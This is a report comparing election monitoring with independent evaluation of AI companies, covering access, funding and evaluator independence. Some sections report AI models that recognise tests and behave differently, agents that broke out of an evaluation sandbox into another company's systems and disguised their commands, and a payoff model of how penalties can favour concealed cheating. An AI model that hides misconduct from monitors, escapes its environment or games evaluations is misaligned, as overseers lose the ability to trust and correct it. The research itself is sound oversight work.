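Misconduct can also move to a later stage. *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) describes how Michael Callen and James Long tested a way to monitor the adding-up of results in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. They warned the managers of randomly chosen polling centres that someone would photograph the posted tally sheets and compare them with the official totals. Theft of election materials fell by about 60 per cent, and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25 per cent. A photograph costs far less than an observer who stays all day. However, like a quick count, it misses votes stuffed into the boxes earlier, so managers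 who expect a photograph still have a reason to cheat that way.

### Governments that manipulate more carefully

Emily Beaulieu and Hyde argue that the same thing happens to whole governments. Aid, trade and prestige increasingly depend on a favourable verdict from observers, so a ruler who wants to cheat has a reason to choose methods that observers will not criticise. They call this "strategic manipulation" in a passage quoted by the political science blog Good Authority. Opposition parties then have more to lose, because foreigners may certify a rigged election. Beaulieu and Hyde find that international monitors make an opposition boycott more likely.

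*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* finds that inviting observers is associated with a rise of 1.7 points on the Polity scale, a widely used rating of democracy from −10 to 10, and that a critical report is associated with a fall of 0.9. On average, a government that invites observers and gets a critical report still ends up with a higher rating, and one that avoids the criticism does better still. Governments therefore have an incentive both to invite observers and to avoid criticism. These are correlations, and the people who compile the ratings use observers' reports.

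The obvious objection is that many governments cheat openly. Armenian officials stuffed ballot boxes with observers in the country, and in Peru in 2000 the second-round count initially had 1.4 million more votes than registered voters. Hyde replies that some leaders lack the skill or resources to hide their methods, and that refusing observers would be an admission of fraud. This may be true, but the argument is hard to test because researchers cannot count manipulation that no observer detects. They also cannot randomly assign observers to countries. The Ghanaian experiments support the argument only for local party agents.

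### Should reviews of AI companies be unannounced?

An AI developer that knows when evaluators are coming can tidy its documents, brief its staff and choose what the evaluators see. *Fixed or just hidden* (Hochberg 2026) gives an example from public testing. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. A company that picks the best performer of 27 will get a higher score than its typical variant would, even if nobody breaks a rule.

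*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers how to time reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with employee-like access. A developer that chooses the timing may hold reviews only when it expects good findings. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. If reviews were unannounced, the developer would know the agreed period in which evaluators could arrive, but not the day. The evaluators would be more likely to see normal practice, and the developer would have a reason to keep its standards up all year. Inspectors of nuclear material, medicine factories and British restaurants already work this way.

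The case against unannounced reviews is mostly practical. Evaluators need vetting, managed computers and supervision before they can see sensitive systems, and a company may have to pause a large training run for them. Developers host these reviews voluntarily and may refuse if the terms are too disruptive. Surprise also adds little where the evidence is hard to alter in advance. Charnock and colleagues would rather have evaluators present all the time, with periodic reviews as a stopgap, but they warn that employees may respond to constant presence by censoring themselves or moving sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see.

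Election practice suggests a compromise, though this is an inference that does not come from the election sources. Everyone knows the date of an election, but observers keep secret which polling stations they will visit. A developer and its evaluators could likewise agree on dates, vetting and equipment in advance, then choose by lottery on the day which teams' records to examine. Records from earlier months would be especially useful, because staff would have written them without knowing which ones the evaluators would examine. The developer would still need to keep complete records and be unable to alter them.

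### AI models that recognise a test

The AI system may also behave differently during a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by showing models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

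Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions fell as awareness rose. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside a test.

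Companies have since replaced both models, and the new ones are probably no worse at spotting a test. According to Hochberg, language models "often know when they are evaluated". An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model that expects an inspection may hide its conduct rather than stop. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They wrongly believed that the evaluation's scorer would audit their transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined, agents had managed to disguise some of the commands they ran. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts at disguise it saw affected the logs its own monitors read.

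### Penalties that favour concealment

When a developer catches a model cheating, it can penalise the behaviour in further training. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares this to natural selection. If a monitor misses some kinds of cheating, a penalty removes the kinds it sees and leaves the others in place. His mathematical model works out when this happens. A model in training receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that the task is impossible. Once the developer withholds the reward from any cheating that the monitor detects, the average payoffs are:

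open cheating = 1 − dₒ − k

concealed cheating = 1 − dₖ − c − k

honest work = (1 − w)(1 − e)

Here dₒ and dₖ are the probabilities that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating, respectively. The cost of cheating is k, the extra cost of concealing it is c, and the cost of honest work is e, while w is the model's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible.

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating, that k and c are each 0.05, and that e is 0.3. Open cheating is then worth 0.05 to the model and concealed cheating 0.60. Honest work is worth 0.70 on a task the model is sure it can solve and nothing on an impossible one. The penalty therefore deters cheating on tasks the model is sure it can solve, but concealed cheating is worth more than honest work once the model puts the chance that a task is impossible above 14 per cent.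 To make concealed cheating worth less than honest work on impossible tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 per cent of it.

The developer could easily misread the result. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are impossible and the model can identify them. Before the penalty, it cheats openly on every task, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of them. Afterwards, it cheats only on the impossible tasks and conceals it, so the monitor flags 3 per cent. Cheating has fallen, but to 10 per cent of tasks rather than 3. Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer never uses in training. If the second monitor catches 80 per cent of concealed cheating, it will flag 8 per cent of tasks, and the 5-point gap would indicate that the model is hiding some of its cheating. The test fails if the model has learned to evade both monitors, or if they differ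 for some other reason, such as how often they flag honest work.

Hochberg suggests two alternatives to relying on a penalty. Developers can fix the flaw that rewarded cheating, which removes the reward whether or not a monitor detects the cheating. They can also reward a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, while checking a sample of these reports so that the model does not give up on solvable tasks.

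Nobody has tested the payoff conditions on the training of a language model, and the related evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, a reasoning model trained against a monitor kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. He also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers penalised coding models for signs of deception. Among the 119 runs with the lowest deception scores, 75 produced programs that passed a visible test noticeably more often than they passed the full set of tests, so a low score was poor evidence of honest work. However, the largest gaps between the two pass rates became rarer as the penalty increased, from 21 of 29 runs with no penalty to 13 of 90 with the heaviest, so penalties did more good than harm in those experiments.

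### How far the comparison with polling officials holds

Polling officials know when an observer is in the room. CODEO's observers wear uniforms, though the public learns which stations they will visit only when the polls open. An AI model has to infer from its input whether anyone is checking, and it can mistake a test for ordinary use or the reverse. A watchdog that uses an ordinary account and writes as a typical user would may therefore avoid an observer effect that a uniformed observer cannot.

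A difference between watched and unwatched behaviour can also weaken a watchdog's evidence. In Armenia, election observers lowered the incumbent's vote at the polling stations they visited, and researchers could measure this by comparing those stations with unvisited ones. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them and differently everywhere else, which leaves the tester with no unobserved group to compare.

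Fear of punishment cannot explain a model's behaviour as simply as it explains an official's. An official may face a court or lose a job, whereas a model's response to scrutiny comes mainly from its earlier training. Copies of one model also run in thousands of places at once, so misconduct is more likely to move from one kind of task to another than from one place to another. Hochberg cites a study in which Anthropic gave standard safety training to models that had learned to cheat, after which the models behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when they worked as agents.

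### What a randomised trial of AI monitoring would look like

A developer could adapt the Ghanaian design to the AI agents its own staff use. It would divide the agents into groups, each with its own shared servers and message channels, and randomly assign each group no extra monitoring, a little or a lot. Within each group assigned extra monitoring, it would randomly choose which agents to monitor. Comparing unmonitored agents in heavily monitored groups with agents in groups with no extra monitoring would show whether misconduct had moved to unmonitored agents.

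The researchers would need an outcome measure that covers every agent equally, as official registration figures did in Ghana. They could use hidden tests of the finished work, or complete logs read by a monitor that the developer does not use in training. Basic safeguards would have to stay on in every group.

They could also test the effect of being monitored separately from the effect of believing it. A random half of the agents in each group would receive a notice that someone is checking their work, whether or not anyone is. If misconduct falls only among the agents that receive the notice, the developer learns that its checks deter misconduct only when it announces them.

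Lotteries between companies would be much weaker because only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Even with 39 constituencies, Ichino and Schündeln's estimate of the constituency-wide effect was uncertain. METR did not use a lottery for its reviews inside developers. It examined Anthropic's monitoring by agreement, as a pilot, and went into OpenAI because of the July incident. Neither review can show how the company's systems would have behaved without the visit.

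Outsiders could run a smaller trial without any company's help. In the invented example of a chatbot that got 14 per cent of 200 voting questions wrong, the watchdog could publish 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. After the company's next update, it would ask all 200 again. If the error rate fell to 4 per cent on the published questions but stayed at 13 per cent on the secret ones, the company would have corrected the answers it knew about and little else. If both fell to 5 per cent, the chatbot would have improved beyond the published questions. If the watchdog then published the secret questions, it could not reuse them for another such comparison. A company that logs activity on the watchdog's accounts may also be able to find them.

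## What makes a watchdog independent, and how can outsiders tell?

Most readers of a watchdog's report can't repeat the work behind it, because they can't go back to the polling station or test a model that the company hasn't released. They have to ask instead who could have influenced the people who did the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources for the test.

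Money is the easiest influence to see, but an AI company also decides who gets access and on what terms, and it may be an evaluator's next employer. Election observers have two decades of experience with how well written rules prevent such influence.

### The codes that observers wrote

The 2005 declaration for international missions came with a code of conduct for individual observers. Citizen groups then wrote their own version, GNDEM's *Declaration of Global Principles for Non-partisan Election Observation and Monitoring* (2012). Representatives of their regional networks met in Johannesburg in May 2010, sent a draft to all 125 members of the worldwide network for comment, and presented the final text at the United Nations in April 2012. By then more than 160 groups in over 75 countries had endorsed it.

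| | International missions (2005) | Citizen groups (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No money or infrastructure from the host government; disclose sources on reasonable request | Be open about funding; refuse any source or condition that would hinder impartial work |
| Conflicts of interest | No observers with political, economic or other conflicts | The same, plus a signed pledge to resign if a conflict develops |
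| Method | Cover the whole process, not only election day; say so if the mission covers only part of it | Use the most systematic methods practicable; name the standards applied |
| Public reports | Announce the mission's mandate and membership; publish a preliminary statement and a final report | Report regularly, covering good and bad, with enough documentation for others to verify serious problems |
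| Conduct | Do not obstruct officials; base conclusions on verifiable evidence; leave public comment to the mission | Express no public preference for a party; reject favours and threats; leave public comment to the organisation |

The two codes treat funding differently because the groups have different funders. For an international mission, the obvious funder to avoid is the host government. A citizen group may have many donors at home and abroad, so it has to decide for itself whether any of them could hinder its work.

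Both codes allow observers to have opinions. Citizen observers promise that they are not candidates or party activists, and that they will put aside their personal views except when they vote. This seems a reasonable standard for AI evaluators too. METR, for example, openly states that humanity could lose control of AI systems. This view doesn't make its test results wrong, but it is a good reason for METR to publish methods that people who disagree can check.

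Both codes are weak on enforcement. If someone accuses an observer of breaking the rules, the observer's own organisation investigates and can dismiss the observer. Under the 2012 code, this authority "rests solely with the leadership of the endorsing organization". A group that departs from the declaration must publicly explain why and be ready to answer questions from other endorsers. But neither code creates an outside body that could investigate an organisation or remove it from the list of endorsers.

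### Why careful missions still endorse bad elections

The political scientist Judith Kelley studied why monitors sometimes approve elections with serious flaws, first in the article *D-Minus Elections* (2009) and then in the book *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), which uses data on more than 600 missions and 1,300 elections. She found that the number and seriousness of irregularities did not fully explain the monitors' verdicts.

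Some of the leniency was due to the monitors' sponsors. Organisations of governments criticised less when their member states were less democratic, and missions were easier on countries that received a lot of foreign aid. Monitors also tended to praise an election that was better than the last one, and to react more strongly to open cheating than to subtler problems such as unfair rules. They were more likely to endorse elections that followed violence, apparently because they feared that criticism would cause more violence.

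These are correlations, and Kelley had to rely on other people's accounts of the irregularities, including the US State Department's, which may also be biased. Still, none of these influences involves a payment from the host government, so a ban on such payments can't remove them. Some come from good intentions, such as wanting to encourage a new democracy. Softening a verdict for that reason may be defensible, but readers will take the verdict as a description of the election.

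AI evaluators face a similar temptation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model, so they may avoid findings that could make them lose that access. They add that bad publicity after a company reports a safety incident could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

### Missions that only imitate observation

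Other missions arrive intending to approve the election. Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley called them "zombie" monitors in *Vote of the Living Dead*, a 2013 Foreign Policy article about Azerbaijan's presidential election that October. The election commission's phone app showed results the day before the vote. ODIHR's observers rated the count as bad or very bad at 58 per cent of the polling stations where they watched it, but most other foreign delegations praised the election.

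Observers were similarly split over Ukraine's 2004 presidential election. Those from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, approved the second round. The OSCE's mission condemned it, and Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled it.

An observer mission that approves an election is useful to a government even if few foreigners believe it. State television can show people with foreign accents and official badges praising the vote, and the government can say that the experts disagree.

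Signing a code does not prove that a mission is serious. One of the delegations that praised the Azerbaijani election came from the European Parliament and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, both of which GNDEM lists as supporters of the 2012 declaration.

### How to tell a serious mission from an imitation

Outsiders can ask what the mission could have seen. A delegation that arrives two days before the vote knows very little about voter registration or months of television coverage. A serious mission explains how many people it sent, when they arrived, where they went, who chose the places and what officials prevented it from seeing. Under the 2012 declaration, citizen groups that face restrictions should identify them, their causes and their probable effect on the work.

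Outsiders can also look for evidence that someone else could check, such as CCMG's station-by-station comparison in Zambia. An imitation mission can copy the badges and the press conference, but would find it much harder to invent results from hundreds of polling stations that match what party agents wrote down on election night.

A watchdog's past verdicts also help outsiders judge its independence. The Bulgarian observers of 1990 confirmed a result that many of their own leaders disliked. An organisation that has never published anything unwelcome to its sponsors may have been lucky in the elections it observed, but that is hard to believe after ten or twenty elections. A wrong verdict is not enough to show that a mission was an imitation, because serious missions also make mistakes, as critics of the early statements on Kenya's 2017 election pointed out.

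AI companies could find friendly evaluators of their own, though this is inferred from their incentives, not documented. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that the public sometimes doesn't even learn who the evaluator was. A company could approach several firms, hire the least demanding one and quote its most favourable sentence. Standard, published contract terms would make this harder.

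### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI developers. The rule on employees matters because many own shares in their company, so their wealth depends on its reputation. METR relies on foundations and individual donors, with some support from government bodies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

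METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any remaining ones in its company assessments.

The main complication is that METR uses a significant quantity of free tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. The 2005 declaration rules out accepting infrastructure, as well as money, from a host government, and free tokens seem similar to infrastructure.

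The comparison is inexact. Evaluators have to use an unreleased model to test it, so tokens for that purpose are a form of access, much like admission to a polling station. Tokens used for unrelated research or everyday engineering are closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. An evaluator in this position could publish the value of its free tokens and how much it used for each purpose, so readers could see how much it would lose if a company withdrew them.

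By contrast, the evaluator Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that evaluators should earn a living from their work, as people do in established industries. Under these norms, Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation.

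Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but they can't remove an evaluator's hope of being hired again, which Brundage and colleagues consider the harder problem. METR avoids that pressure but depends on donors, and most evaluators would struggle to raise $71 million. Under either arrangement, a company can still refuse access next time.

### AEF-1, a first common standard

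In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published *AEF-1*, the nearest equivalent to the observers' declarations. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The forum has eight founding members, all in the United States or Britain, including METR, the research organisation RAND and the AI evaluation nonprofit Transluce. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has endorsed *AEF-1*'s key provisions.

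As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators' payment must not depend on their findings, and that they must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

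The observers' declarations contain much less about resources. Observers mostly need permission to enter a polling station and can bring everything else themselves. An AI evaluator with only two days of access to a model can't do much, even with a perfect conflict-of-interest policy.

The organisations that follow AEF-1 wrote it themselves, as election observers did with their codes. Their experience is valuable, but outsiders may suspect them of writing rules they already meet. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Election observers have never had such a body. One might help them, but a government that approved its standards would be setting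 rules for its own critics. An AI company has no such power over a regulator's standards, though it may lobby hard to weaken them.

### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

METR's May 2026 report shows how much can depend on the terms of an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that began in February. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

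Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the unedited text of their reasoning, as well as non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report using the approved facts, along with tests of public models and published research.

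It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

METR kept editorial control of the public report because the companies had no right to approve it. It sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. In some earlier arrangements, METR had submitted evaluation reports to the company for review and approval.

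METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. Under a "silent exit" option, a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left after seeing their private reports, the public would have read an accurate report on the other four with no reason to suspect that it covered only the better ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it.

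The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It said the companies had removed nothing else important, but acknowledged that it had not flagged the removal of some interesting supporting details. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

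METR's concern for its working relationships with companies affected how it handled redactions and was one reason for the exit option. It also led METR to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and to try not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

Leaving out unsupported claims is good practice. Avoiding comparisons between companies does the public more harm, because customers and regulators would often like to know which company has the weakest safeguards. Media monitors publish each channel's figures side by side. They can do so because they record broadcasts without needing permission, so an offended broadcaster can't cut off their evidence.

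METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. One modest improvement would be to name every company that starts an assessment and say whether it finished. Companies might then refuse to start, which is probably why METR offered the exit option. But people would at least learn something from a public refusal. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company withholds access without a good reason.

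### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Several proposals would stop AI companies from paying their assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. They put this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for top companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

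Koivula and Tlaie point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud. A common fund would remove that kind of direct financial tie. Four companies contributing at the proposed rate would provide $40 million to $200 million, a large sum for a field whose best-known nonprofit evaluators have a few dozen staff each.

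How the fund is controlled matters more than its size. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. That is practical, but the companies could influence the fund if they helped choose its managers or could stop contributing after a bad report. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that the real test of independence is who can fire the supervisor. They want evaluators inside AI companies to be paid from a pooled fund under an independent body, with a written procedure for taking concerns to the company's board and then to that body. They would also let the evaluators stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above an agreed level of capability.

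They take bank supervision as their model, but secure funding only allows a supervisor to act and does not ensure that it will. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Kelley similarly found that election monitors were lenient towards governments that were not paying them.

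A company could also contribute generously to the fund and still give its assessors poor access. Pooled money therefore reduces only financial dependence, though that is important for evaluators that live on fees. Insurers are another possible source of payment, and they have a reason to want accurate assessments because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, levies and funds run by regulators but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

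### Rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on revenue

Familiarity can also weaken scrutiny. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must. METR published six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between March and November 2026. Reviewers who return that often know where to look and probably spend less time on basic questions, but they also get to know the staff and may find it harder to criticize them harshly.

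Strict rotation would be difficult because there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation, many of them in government institutes. A less demanding option would be to keep the experienced evaluator and have a second organisation check a sample of its work, much as media monitors double-code a sample of broadcasts.

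Cooling-off periods are waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their evaluators. Someone who left a developer last month may still own its shares or have friends on the team under review, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer may not want to offend it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Many people with the right skills have recently worked for an AI company, so the paper suggests that a recent employee could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, but this can be hard because employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly.

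Other professions limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. Under a 10 per cent limit, an evaluator that charged one developer $600,000 would need a total income of at least $6 million. An evaluator that worked only for the four companies in METR's pilot, and charged them equally, would get 25 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for frontier AI may need to be higher, or that evaluators may need clients outside frontier AI.

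### Levels of assurance

An honest evaluator can still mislead people who think it checked more than it did. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which would show how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
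| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to model internals; logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to models; any decision or process; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
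| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-2, auditors need cooling-off periods and several sources of income. From AAL-3 up, their funding must come from someone other than the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

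The labels would be useful for the same reason as the observers' rule that a mission covering only part of an election must say so. "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" means much less after three weeks with a chatbot interface than after a year with full access. However, a company could still advertise an AAL-1 review as an "independent audit" and leave out the level. Some of the people behind the proposal, including Brundage, also work for evaluators and auditing organisations and would gain if companies bought more audits. That is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but it doesn't affect the table's account of what each kind of access can reveal.

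### Who controls the models and the computers?

Evaluators sometimes write the questions for a test that other people run. Adan and colleagues studied this arrangement in November 2026 with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is about who controls the evaluation, access is about the terms on which evaluators can use the resources, and adequacy is about whether those resources are good enough. Independence is about whether evaluators can choose their subject, publish their findings and continue the work without anyone's permission.

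Power over an evaluation can be divided into design authority, which is control over what the test covers and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and access to models. A research grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, because the evaluator controls it for the funded period and a provider can't withdraw it at will. Free credits from a technology company count as only partial control.

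Three researchers separately coded twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and settled their differences by discussion. Five of the projects show the pattern:

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute, joint tests of AI agents | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Uhura, tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | African-led | External | Partial |
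| InkubaLM, a South African language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition in Uganda | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti, a South African language project | African-led | African-led | High |

Projects were at most partly independent when African researchers designed the work but did not control the infrastructure. In the joint tests of AI agents, the Kenyan institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools. The Kenyan institute therefore had no documented way to repeat the test or change the scoring.

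The finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators who can't do this score lower. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a documented pattern in a small number of cases, not a statistical finding. The two projects with high independence were also small. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation grant, and the SAfriSenti team worked mostly on its universities' own machines. These projects therefore offer little evidence about how anyone could independently test a frontier model.

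Poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten government AI institutes in three joint testing exercises, and Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running the models in any of them. We can't tell from the records whether either country chose this. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans, who could best have spotted the errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools.

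METR is independent in some respects but not others under this framework, although Adan and colleagues did not assess it. METR chooses its methods and has its own funding, but companies control the unreleased models METR wants to test and supply some of its tokens. A developer that runs a test on its own computers may also be able to see the questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure testing environments that the company can't watch, and a commitment from companies not to train models on the evaluators' material without consent.

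Models with openly published weights are an exception, because an evaluator with enough computing power can download one and run it privately as often as it likes, and the developer can't take it back. For the strongest models, whose weights companies keep private, an evaluator's independence still depends on the terms of access.

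## What access do observers get, and what do AI developers allow?

Election observers also need permission, but governments and observer organisations agreed on most of the terms long ago, and the terms are public. AI developers still negotiate with one evaluator at a time. In 2026 they began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices.

### How observers get in

In Copenhagen in 1990, the states that now form the OSCE promised to invite each other's observers to their national elections. Before an election, the OSCE's election observation office, ODIHR, sends a small team to meet officials, parties and journalists and to recommend how many observers to send. The European Union signs an agreement with the host country that sets out the EU mission's rights and duties.

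The 2005 declaration lists guarantees that an organisation should get from the host before sending a mission. Observers must be able to attend every stage of the election, travel freely, talk to anyone involved and publish without interference. The host may not pick the mission's members, try to limit its size or make observers sign confidentiality agreements about election technology or procedures. AI evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, partly because some of what they see could help an attacker or a competitor.

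Observers need accreditation to use these guarantees, because polling officials admit only people with the right badge. An election commission that doesn't want scrutiny can issue few badges. In January 2021 Uganda's commission turned down more than 75 per cent of the US embassy's accreditation requests. The embassy cancelled its observation, saying that the 15 people accredited could not observe meaningfully. Some citizen groups can't nominate their own observers. Russian law gives that right to parties, candidates and official advisory bodies called public chambers, so an independent group's volunteers need a nomination from one of them to enter a polling station.

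Observers also need the results from each polling station to check the total. In 2022 Kenya's electoral commission put images of the result forms from more than 46,000 polling stations on a public website, where anyone could add up the results. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner but never published results by polling station. The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, said it could not verify the outcome. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines and posted them online. The sheets showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one.

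Media monitors can record broadcasts without anyone's permission, but they usually need a social media company's tools to collect millions of public posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used for this, in August 2024.

### Sixty observers for Russia

Before Russia's parliamentary election of September 2021, ODIHR's advance team recommended 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers. The Russian authorities, citing the pandemic, said they would admit 50 from ODIHR and 10 from the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly. ODIHR replied that Russia's health rules did not seem to prevent a full mission. On 4 August both organisations announced that they would not observe the election.

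A mission of 50 people could still have noticed widespread fraud on election day. If 15 had formed the core team and the other 35 had come only for the voting, the 35 would have made 17 pairs and, at ten polling stations each, could have visited 170 stations in a day. The full mission's 420 short-term observers could have visited 2,100. If officials broke the rules at 10 per cent of stations and the pairs chose stations at random, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 percentage points for the small mission and 1.3 for the full one. The small mission would have had nobody in the regions during the campaign.

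ODIHR objected mainly to letting the host choose the number of observers. A government that can set a limit of 50 can set it at 20 next time. Refusing had a downside, because ODIHR published no report on the election, while observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States attended and praised it. Russia did not invite ODIHR to observe its 2024 presidential election.

### Five levels of access to an AI system

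Like an observer, an AI evaluator can face a choice between restricted access and none, but access to an AI system has more levels than an observer's accreditation.

| Access | What outsiders can use | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | An ordinary account | The answers users get | The model and filters behind an answer; unreleased models |
| Developer interface | A connection for software, with adjustable settings | How a released model responds to thousands of questions | How the company's own app, with its extra safeguards, would respond |
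| Pre-release model | A nearly final version, sometimes with safeguards removed | Dangerous abilities before the public gets the model | Problems earlier in training; how the company uses the model itself |
| Model internals | The model's weights and internal calculations, or the ability to retrain it | Signs that it recognises a test; behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out | Whether staff monitor and restrict the model properly |
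| Embedded assessment | The developer's systems, staff and documents | Whether safeguards work as installed | Anything outside the agreed scope |

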